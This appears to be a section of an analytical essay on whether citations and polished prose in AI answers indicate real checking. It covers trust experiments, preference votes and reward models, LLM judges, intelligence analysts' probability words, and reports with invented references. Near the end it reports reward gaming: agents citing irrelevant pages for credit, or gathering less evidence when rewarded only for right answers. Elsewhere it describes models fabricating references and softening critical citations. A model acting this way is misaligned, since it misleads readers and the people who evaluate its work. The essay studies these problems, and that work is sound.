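Premise 4, that readers take the form of citation as evidence of checking, depends on how people respond to citations in a chatbot's answers. Their responses also matter for later models, because developers use people's choices between answers in post-training.

### Does a citation make an answer more believable?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect readers' trust, using 303 people from an online research panel. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were numbers that showed a web address only when the participant moved the mouse over them.

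Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. The gain of roughly 0.4 points is modest, and less certain than the published tests suggest, because those tests assume that some 3,000 ratings are independent even though each person gave about ten.

The researchers added citations only after each answer was finished, so none showed where the answer had come from. They sent the answer to a search engine and attached the top results, which they called valid citations without checking whether the pages supported the answer. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, they instead attached web addresses from searches on other people's questions, so a cited page could be about an unrelated topic.

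The results do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, after adjustment for age, education and similar factors. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because people who check an answer may already doubt it. Taken at face value, the regression puts answers with random citations, checked or not, about 0.13 points above answers without citations, but Ding and colleagues do not test that difference.

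The lower score for random citations is puzzling because both kinds of citation looked identical until someone hovered over them, and participants did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77 per cent). For those answers alone to lower the overall average by 0.27, their ratings would have had to drop by nearly three points. People who had uncovered a random citation also did not trust later answers less. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the two groups of participants.

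Participants who checked citations tended to report less trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted this because they read the philosopher Annette Baier as treating trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone. The result cannot show whether checking lowered participants' trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, 2025) provides firmer evidence about bad citations. In this preregistered experiment with a representative sample of the US population, links raised trust in AI-generated search answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

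### When sources helped people reject wrong answers

Links could also make people less gullible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that readers may follow the links and catch mistakes, or may take the links as a sign of credibility and accept the answer unchecked.

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants could consult answers from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers recorded how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

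| What Theta supplied | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, links led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, participants accepted it almost as often as when it came with neither. This matters because chatbots normally explain their answers, and many now add links too.

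Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong and links were offered, participants reached the right answer in 37.0 per cent of cases in which they clicked and 24.2 per cent of those in which they didn't. Without links, the figure was 19.5 per cent. If those who clicked would otherwise have done as badly as everyone else, slightly more than half of the improvement came from the quarter of cases in which somebody clicked. But those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

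Even so, participants reached the wrong answer in nearly two thirds of the attempts in which they clicked on a source. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so participants had a much better chance of finding the truth than readers of fabricated references would have.

Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. With links, participants also thought Theta had justified its wrong answers better, and they were less inclined to ask a follow-up question. So although the links led some people to reject a wrong answer, most participants were still mistaken, and average confidence was higher.

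This helps to reconcile the experiments. Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues also recorded whether people accepted answers known to be false. Links can raise average trust while helping a minority of people spot mistakes. Ding and colleagues did not grade GPT-4's answers, many of which were probably right, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

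The conditions also differed because Kim and colleagues displayed full web addresses and asked questions with a definite right answer, which gave people a reason to look at the sources. They warn that fake or broken links would presumably not help and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Li and Aral found that such links did make answers look more trustworthy.

Twenty-nine participants also wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it gave no sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One took a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source", but a reader cannot check whether that is true by clicking the link.

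Premise 4 therefore holds, with a qualification. Many readers give an answer credit for appearing to have sources, but some also use real sources to catch wrong answers.

Readers may check the evidence for a claim more often if it is in front of them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations in a chatbot that analyses records of events in time order. The citations showed the steps and results behind each claim within the answer, so participants did not have to open a web page or other document to see the evidence. Participants who saw these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation.

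The same paper wrongly credits Kim and colleagues with finding that sources work especially well alongside highlighted inconsistencies. Kim and colleagues had only suggested highlighting for future designs. They found that participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. In the Brazil question, for example, Theta answered yes but then gave population figures that put Brazil's share at about half.

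### How often people look

People check citations less in ordinary use than in experiments. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. The Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the 900 American adults whose browsing it studied clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages with such a summary.

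People click on citations more often in experiments, probably because they know that someone wants them to judge the answers. Kim and colleagues' online participants clicked in 25.8 per cent of the cases where they could. The 16 people who were thinking aloud with a researcher did so in 63.8 per cent.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and did not mention references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22 and 12 per cent. The students were mostly satisfied, even with Qwen, whose references had the lowest accuracy score. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the pattern fits the larger studies.

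A low click rate doesn't necessarily mean readers are careless. Someone who looks up a composer's date of birth on Wikipedia has little reason to open the source. Occasional checking can also protect other readers, since anyone who finds a bad reference on Wikipedia can correct it. But a chatbot usually writes each answer for one user, so if she doesn't check the citations, probably nobody will. Even if she finds a mistake, the next person to ask may get it too.

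The number of references a chatbot gives can depend on how a company has set up its product, so readers who don't check them can't assume that a long list means a lot of evidence. Ouyang and Narechania asked each chatbot 30 questions, five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, while DeepSeek gave about two. They attribute Claude's constant number to a fixed limit in the system.

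*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people engage more with sources when the evidence is built into the answer, for example behind a drop-down button. It concludes that the best design is still unclear.

### How a vote becomes a reward

Developers often collect preference data by showing someone two answers to the same question and asking which is better. The person seldom has to give a reason. To use thousands of such votes in training, developers can build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in scores into the probability that a judge will choose answer A over answer B:

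P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of winning the vote. If one scores 0.2 higher, its chance is about 55 per cent. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded votes as well as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a person needing to read them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

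If voters tend to choose answers with more references but rarely open any, the reward model can learn to give points for references. The language model can then learn to supply them, even if no one intended either result.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where visitors asked whatever they liked, received answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. The researchers then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which were associated with winning.

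Answers with more citations tended to win. Between otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's standardised scale went with about a 55 per cent chance of winning (coefficient 0.209). The same advantage in length went with about a 58 per cent chance (coefficient 0.334).

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect, either because some voters noticed them or because the effect was too small to detect in the data. Many irrelevant citations were to pages on a related subject, or to pages that said slightly less than the answer did. A voter would have had to open and read the page to discover this.

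The researchers acknowledge that these results are only correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also be more detailed, and voters may have liked the detail. The language model that labelled the citations may also have made mistakes. In a separate comparison between a Gemini model with search and the same model without it, the researchers hid the citations in case they influenced voters. They ran this comparison on a general chat site, where visitors had not come for search. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties.

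### What researchers preferred

Expert voters might reward better citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines two collections of votes by researchers, SciArena and ResearchQA, in which the judges could consult the cited sources. For each feature of an answer, the paper estimates how much the chance of winning changed when the difference between the two competing answers on that feature grew by one standard deviation.

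| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Members of the public | 102 researchers | 31 annotators at PhD level |
| Questions | Their own, on any subject | Scientific | Scientific, drawn from survey articles |
| Votes analysed | 12,652 | 12,249 | 169 |
| More citations | More likely to win | 3.5 points less likely | 6.5 points less likely |
| More varied citations | Not reported | 1.8 points more likely | 11.7 points more likely |

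The measure of variety, Shannon entropy, reflects how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different works. It is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the works cited, where p is the share of citations that go to each work. An answer that cites one paper ten times scores 0, one that cites five papers twice each scores 2.3, and one that cites ten papers once each scores 3.3.

Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of the number and variety of citations together, so the researchers' apparent dislike of additional citations applies to answers whose citations are equally varied. Among such answers, one with more citations is mostly repeating the same sources. Researchers may find that tiresome and still welcome a citation to a new work, so the result conflicts less with Search Arena than it first seems to.

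There are other reasons to be cautious in comparing them. Hou and colleagues controlled for differences in what the answers said. Their analysis of SciArena left out answers without citations, so it can't show whether researchers prefer a cited answer to an uncited one. The judges had access to the sources but may not have opened them. In ResearchQA they were 10.1 points less likely to choose an answer when its citations and reference list matched less well, but anyone can spot a missing entry without reading the sources.

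This study is also correlational, so it does not prove that citations changed anyone's vote. But Hou and colleagues point out that a model judge can learn to rely on a feature that did not influence the original voters. If thorough answers happen to contain more references, a reward model may reward the references themselves. A language model could then raise its score by adding references, which is easier than being thorough.

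It is plausible that training a language model on these votes would make its citations more numerous or less relevant, but neither study tested this. Such an effect would add to the pressure from scoring rules that reward guessing, because a model that left out a doubtful reference might lose votes as well as marks. Judging by the votes in SciArena, the pressure from votes could be weaker, or even reversed, if developers relied on specialists.

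### When a language model does the grading

Expert votes are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. It can grade thousands of answers quickly, but unless someone gives it search tools or the documents, it grades without seeing the sources, much like a reader who never clicks the citations.

Chen and colleagues reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fake references could sway LLM judges, a weakness they called authority bias. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues failed to replicate the effect. These conflicting results make it unsafe to assume that every LLM judge scores an answer higher for citing an invented source.

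The newer results from Hou and colleagues suggest that judges differ considerably in how they respond to citations. They gave four openly available models the same pairs of answers that the researchers had judged, but no access to the sources. On SciArena, all four favoured varied citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points compared with 1.8. Skywork, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations. Llama showed a much smaller effect in the same direction, and Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. On ResearchQA, none of the four penalised mismatches between the citations and the reference list as human judges did.

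Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists of some answers while leaving the text alone. In separate tests, they changed the publication years to future ones, changed them to wrong past ones, shuffled the words in the titles, and swapped the web addresses between entries.

The judges noticed some of the citation errors. Wrong years and scrambled titles made them 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the damaged answer. But every judge reacted more strongly to wrong past years than to future ones, even though a future publication date is impossible. The opposite would have made more sense if they had been looking for fabrication. Wrong past dates may have made the sources look outdated, but the experiment does not explain the difference.

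Swapping the addresses had the smallest effect, between 2.0 and 4.0 points, and the effect was statistically significant for only two of the judges. But this may be the worst of the four faults for a reader who wants to check a claim, because a swapped address leads to a different paper.

Hou and colleagues spoiled existing references rather than adding convincing fake ones, so they did not test authority bias directly. A judge that marks down scrambled titles might still reward an invented reference with a sensible title and a believable date, which language models are good at writing. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents and clear instructions for assessing citations. They recommend something similar for human judges, since even experts can assess citations lazily.

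## Expert prose as a sign of expert work

An answer with no references can still look well researched. Policy analysts, management consultants and intelligence officers share a vocabulary, tone and layout. They open their reports with the main judgements, grade forecasts with words like "likely", give precise figures, hedge their claims and put the arguments for and against under separate headings.

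A report on a closed port might include the sentence "The port will likely reopen by June at 62 per cent of its former capacity, although labour disputes could delay a full recovery." Because 62 is not a round number, a reader may assume that somebody obtained figures for the cranes and berths rather than guessing. "Likely" suggests that the writer weighed the evidence about June, and the mention of labour disputes suggests that they considered what could go wrong. But a writer who had done none of this could have produced the same sentence.

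Premises 2 and 4 therefore need testing on register as well as references. Register is harder to check, because a reader can look up a cited article in a catalogue but has no such listing of the evidence an analyst weighed.

### "A serious possibility"

Even when experts had worked hard on a judgement, the words they chose for it could mislead. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, spent years trying to give such words fixed meanings. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he describes an officer who reports that a newly photographed airfield is "almost certainly" military, because the only aircraft there are military and the support area looks like those at known military sites. Kent thinks this evidence makes about 90 per cent of the case, and the officer adds "almost certainly" because the other 10 per cent is missing. The officer might also say that the country will "probably" lengthen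 the runways, though he has almost no evidence for this and the country's leaders may not have decided yet.

In March 1951 an official US estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Staff had drafted it from written contributions by several agencies, about twenty specialists had worked on it, and a committee chaired by the CIA's director had approved the final text. A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed to the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

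So a great deal of work did go into the phrase. Readers could rightly infer that experts had studied the question, but they couldn't tell what the experts had concluded, and the experts had not agreed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table that matched expressions to odds. They began with 11 expressions, decided that the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions, and settled on five. Some of their colleagues laughed. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that phrases such as "may well" convey a useful flavour that a fixed vocabulary would lose. Kent thought such phrases let a writer hint at odds without committing to any. He conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

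A survey by another analyst, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. According to the CIA's introduction to Kent's essay, his effort to quantify these judgements did not prevail.

### What an analyst does to write "likely"

The agencies returned to the problem after a much more serious failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that preceded the invasion. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in 2004, that someone evaluate whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees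 the US agencies, turned this requirement into standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015.

These standards, *ICD 203*, require analysts to take their expressions of likelihood from fixed lists, one of which appears here beside Kent's.

| Kent's expression | Chance | *ICD 203* expression | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
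| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Kent treated "likely" as a synonym for "probable", and the word now covers somewhat lower odds than it did in his table. His table also had no expression for a 15 per cent chance.

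The directive also asks analysts to say what makes them uncertain, such as old or missing information, and how much a judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would make them more or less certain. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets rules for documenting sources.

Suppose an analyst working under these rules wants to write that the port will likely reopen by June. She collects reports on the repairs and considers how recent they are and whether their authors have seen the site. If she decides the chance is 85 per cent, she has to write "very likely" instead. She explains that her judgement assumes the new cranes will arrive in April, so readers know to reconsider it if the cranes are late. Her reviewers can ask to see the evidence, and an evaluator may later grade the report. Analysts no doubt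 skip some of these steps, but a colleague can find out whether they did.

A language model without search can write "likely" whenever the context makes it a plausible next word. After "The port will", for example, it might give "likely" a probability of 40 per cent and "reopen" 25 per cent (invented figures). These probabilities describe how such sentences tend to continue, not the chance that the port will reopen.

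The model's hedge could still be informative. Human writers tend to use "likely" when they have fairly good evidence, and a model trained on their work may learn to hedge in similar cases. The hidden states that Zhong and colleagues examined also carried information about how well known a paper was, and this information could in principle affect whether a model generates "likely" or "certainly".

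A fair test of this needs many forecasts, because if the port is still shut in June, the analyst can point out that "likely" allowed for that. Of 100 statements that somebody calls "likely" in the directive's sense, between 55 and 80 should turn out true. This is easier to test in a model than in a committee, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions whose answers they already know.

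### Whether models' hedges match their accuracy

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), Jiayu Liu and colleagues recorded how often models were right when they used a particular expression, such as "fairly confident". Each expression's accuracy was fairly stable across questions from the same collection but inconsistent across collections. A reader who has learned how accurate a model's "fairly confident" answers are on one subject therefore can't rely on the phrase meaning the same on another. The directive's fixed ranges were supposed to prevent this inconsistency.

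Readers also tend to believe models too readily. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities models assigned to their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' probabilities, people judged the answers more accurately.

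This last result matters for premise 3 because the models' internal confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, but their ordinary prose did not convey it well. Developers could presumably train models to hedge more informatively, just as they can train them to decline requests for references. But both studies used questions with known answers, and models that companies have since replaced. They do not show how well a current model writing a long policy report would convey how confident it is in each forecast.

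### Polished prose in two million preprints

If polished prose is informative because it takes effort, it should become less informative once a model can produce it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) dated from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the sciences, law and the humanities.

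They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Easy text gets a high score, so Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign to measure complexity. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a complexity of −59.6, and text with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word has a complexity of −7.2. The formula doesn't measure the ideas in a text, so a trivial point in long words counts as complex.

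The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. This is crude, because a good paper posted in May 2024 had hardly any time to get through review. They adjusted for the month of posting and the field, but publication also depends on editors' tastes and authors' persistence.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers that did. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal when they measured syllables per word alone, clauses built on present participles, or promotional language. They found it again among all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference in 2024, where they used referees' scores in place of publication.

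They conclude that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". That is plausible, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Models write more complex prose than people do, so the most complex papers in the machine-assisted group may be those whose authors revised the model's draft least. These authors may have been careless about the research too. Referees may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, even when the research was sound. In that case, some expert readers had already stopped treating polish as a sign of quality, which would count against premise 4 in their case.

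The detector is also imperfect. To build it, the researchers compared abstracts from before 2023 with GPT-3.5 rewrites of them, noted which words became more or less common, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. This method doesn't show which coauthor used a model, or whether someone used one for the body of the paper but not the abstract. It almost certainly misses papers whose authors edited the output heavily. The comparison is therefore mostly between papers with visible traces of a model and all the rest, some of which also had a model's help.

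Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on authors' reputations and universities. This would be a poor substitute, because a famous author can also submit a draft that nobody has checked.

### What fluent prose does for its authors

Good English was always a flawed sign of good research. Writing well took far less effort for people who grew up speaking English, so a referee who took awkward sentences for careless work would have underrated many capable scientists who learned it later. When models make everyone's prose fluent, readers lose a rough guide to quality, but these scientists are no longer held back by something that had little to do with their research.

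Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors first posted an abstract with signs of language model use, they posted more papers than comparable authors whose abstracts showed none. The increase was 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. It was largest for authors most likely to be writing in a second language. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43.0 and 89.3 per cent more, depending on the archive, compared with between 23.7 and 46.2 per cent more for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

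Names and addresses are a rough guide to an author's first language, and the figures count papers without measuring their quality. The timing may also mislead, because an author who is already having a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. Still, the difference between the groups is what one would expect if models mainly save authors the work of writing in English.

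Authors who used models also cited a somewhat wider range of work. They were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, though the difference was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had 2.34 per cent less citation impact. Reading habits changed similarly. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books at a 26.3 per cent higher rate, compared with people who came from Google.

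This may not conflict with the evidence that models favour famous papers. Mobini and colleagues found that bias when GPT-4o was writing reference lists from its weights, whereas the researchers who wrote these preprints could search for sources and choose among them. Bing's chatbot also searched the web. The differences in citation are small, and Kusumegi and colleagues did not test whether the researchers had read the additional works or described them correctly.

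### What the imitation leaves out

The structure of scientific prose gives more direct evidence for premise 2. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) had four models write introductions to research articles, 608 in all, and compared them with the originals. It used a scheme called CARS ("Create a Research Space"), which divides an introduction into standard moves, such as pointing out a gap in existing research. The sequences of moves varied less in the models' introductions than in those by human authors.

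Like "likely", the phrase "little is known" should reflect work the scholar has done. She should have looked for what is known, and a specialist may embarrass her if she missed something. A model can write the same phrase because introductions usually contain it. The models' introductions are so regular that the models seem to have learned the usual order of moves well, perhaps too well, but this regularity doesn't show whether the gaps were real.

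Models also soften disagreement. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) sorted human authors' citations by purpose and found that 21 per cent supported the cited work, 19 per cent contrasted with it and 60 per cent only mentioned it. When models wrote the sentences around the citations, they contrasted less often and turned roughly half of the critical passages into supporting ones. Human annotators saw the same trend, so it was not just an artefact of using a language model for most of the sorting.

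This could be worse for a reader than a fabricated reference. If an author cites a study to dispute it and a model rewrites the sentence as agreement, the reference will still pass any check of its title and date. The calm tone that readers associate with impartial experts may also make the lost disagreement harder to notice. Human authors did something similar in the muscle research Greenberg traced.

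John Gallagher, who studies writing, describes a related fault in *The orbital argumentation of AI writing*. He thinks a model's prose often circles a question without answering it, like the essay of a student who skimmed the book and memorised a few passages. For example, a summary may mention a report's "insights" without describing them. Such prose feels correct when read quickly, and only a slow reader notices that the sentences don't connect.

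Gallagher supports this with two maps that he asked ChatGPT to draw in August 2025. One showed Illinois as a rectangle, with the cities roughly where they would be if the state had that shape. He argues that readers see at once what is wrong with a bad map but overlook similar faults in prose. The comparison is weak evidence, since a model may draw badly and still write a sound argument. He also does not measure how common orbital argumentation is.

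In partial defence, he says that minutes and other routine documents often exist mainly as a record, and that an organisation may prefer them vague. He also recalls a college friend who assembled essays from passages in unread books and usually got good grades. But he thinks human authors nearly always have something at stake when they argue, whereas a model has nothing. His friend at least risked a bad grade, and consultants have more to lose because they sign their reports and charge for them.

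### Reports that outsiders checked

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the department's automated system for penalising some welfare recipients. The 237-page report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book and several other works in the references did not exist, and the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

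In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that its staff had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. This may be true, since Deloitte could have based them on its examination of the system and added the academic references only for appearance. In that case, the references were not the basis for the claims they accompanied. Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, and suspected that the original claim had not been based on any particular source.

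Similarly, a May 2025 US government report on children's health cited studies that journalists at the news site NOTUS could not find. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., led the commission behind the report. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. Some references included a marker that OpenAI's software adds to web addresses. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the health department corrected the list but insisted that the substance of the report was the same.

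In June 2026, Craig Hale of TechRadar reported that a publication about AI by KPMG, another large consulting firm, was full of material that AI had invented. He also relayed a warning from the AI-detection company GPTZero that invented citations are increasing. The same month, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI errors had embarrassed governments. These are only the cases that somebody caught, so they don't show how common the problem is.

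Rudge and the NOTUS journalists could expose these reports because they could look up the references. If Deloitte had left out the academic references and written only that a change was "likely" to help, Rudge could not have discovered that a cited book didn't exist. He would have needed Deloitte's working papers to learn whether anyone had weighed the evidence.

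## What changes when a model can search and read

Rudge learned that the book didn't exist by looking for it, and many models can now search for sources too. OpenAI says its *GPT-6 Astra* can research a subject online and draft a summary. A model that searches before it writes doesn't have to generate references from its weights, so premise 3, that training does not by itself teach or reward checking, is most likely to fail for such models. These products range from search assistants, which answer in a few paragraphs, to research agents, which may run dozens of searches and write a long report.

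### From a search to a cited sentence

Suppose someone asks a research agent whether leaving street lamps on all night reduces burglary. The model writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of titles and web addresses with a short extract, or snippet, from each page. The model picks some pages to open. A program fetches them, converts them to plain text and adds the text to the model's input. The model may search again before it writes its answer and puts a link or a number after each sentence that needs a source.

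A citation can go wrong at every step, as in these invented examples.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing the query | "Street lamps reduce burglary" brings up pages that agree and misses a study that found no effect |
| Reading the results | A snippet begins "burglary fell by a fifth", cutting off the words "fear of" |
| Opening the page | The article is behind a paywall, or the program cuts it off before the results |
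| Writing the sentence | "May have fallen" becomes "fell", or the model adds a figure from its weights |
| Attaching the citation | The link leads to a different page from the one with the figure |
| Writing out the reference | The model fills in missing coauthors or page numbers from its weights |

Some of these faults come from the software around the model. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a tool that opens a page but returns only its first 10,000 characters, roughly 1,600 words. In a long scientific article, that may not get past the introduction. The agents could also search a page for a keyword, but they had to know what to look for.

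### Early models that quoted their evidence

In December 2021 Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only web browser. It searched, followed links and copied passages, then wrote an answer that cited them. The team trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers. The judges assessed whether the copied passages supported the claims and did not have to research the subject themselves.

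People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time. But Nakano and colleagues warned that this training could reward a capable model for picking sources that judges would find convincing, even if those sources gave an unfair picture of the evidence. They thought they already saw signs of this.

Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind made quotations harder to invent. Their model GopherCite, presented in March 2022, had to quote a passage to support each answer, and the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved document. Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time on one set of factual questions, and 67 per cent on questions that needed longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions it was least likely to answer well, the figures rose to about 90 and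 80 per cent.

A genuine quotation can still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. Menick and colleagues concluded that citing evidence is only one part of making a model trustworthy.

### Training that rewards supported citations

Both teams paid people to read the quoted passages. Newer training often uses an LLM judge instead, but the judge doesn't necessarily look at the sources. In *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores each finished report against a list of requirements, and these scores become the reward. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), the judge receives a question, one or more reference answers and the model's answer, with instructions to ignore additional text unless it contradicts a reference answer. Under that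 rule, a right answer gets the same grade whether its citation is relevant or not.

Zhang and colleagues added a reward for support. They used 2,234 artificial puzzle questions, each of which requires several linked facts. An invented question of this kind would be "Which novelist was born in the town where the designer of a certain iron bridge died?" Before training, a language model splits the question into statements: someone designed the bridge, that person died in a town, and the novelist was born there. When an agent has answered, a judge model checks three things:

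1. The answer must name the people and places in the statement.
2. The text that the agent retrieved from its cited pages must support the statement with those names filled in.
3. A chain of other supported statements must connect the statement to the final answer.

With only the first two checks, an agent could earn credit by naming any bridge designer and citing a page about him, even if he had nothing to do with the novelist. Zhang and colleagues report that when they removed the third check, agents learned to do this and their final answers became less accurate. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited addresses per answer, so that an agent couldn't raise its score by citing a huge number of pages.

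The full reward combines a score for the right answer with a score for support:

reward = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × S

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of statements that pass all three checks, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. This invented example has four attempts.

| Attempt | Final answer | Statements that pass | S | Reward |
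|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 8 of 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second | Right | 4 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | Right | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | Wrong | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The average here is 0.64, so training still makes the third attempt more likely, although none of its statements passed. If the fourth attempt had been as good as the first, the average would have been 0.89, and training would have made the third attempt less likely. Training therefore pushes the agent to cite well most strongly on questions it already tends to get right.

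The support reward changed the agents' behaviour. On test questions that broke down into 10.1 statements on average, the larger agent's cited pages supported 6.2 statements before reinforcement learning. Training on right answers alone lowered this to 5.3, while training with the support reward raised it to 6.6. The drop is direct evidence for premise 3, because agents rewarded only for right answers learned to gather less evidence. The rise shows that developers can correct this, at least partly, but it may overstate the improvement because the measure closely follows the reward used in training.

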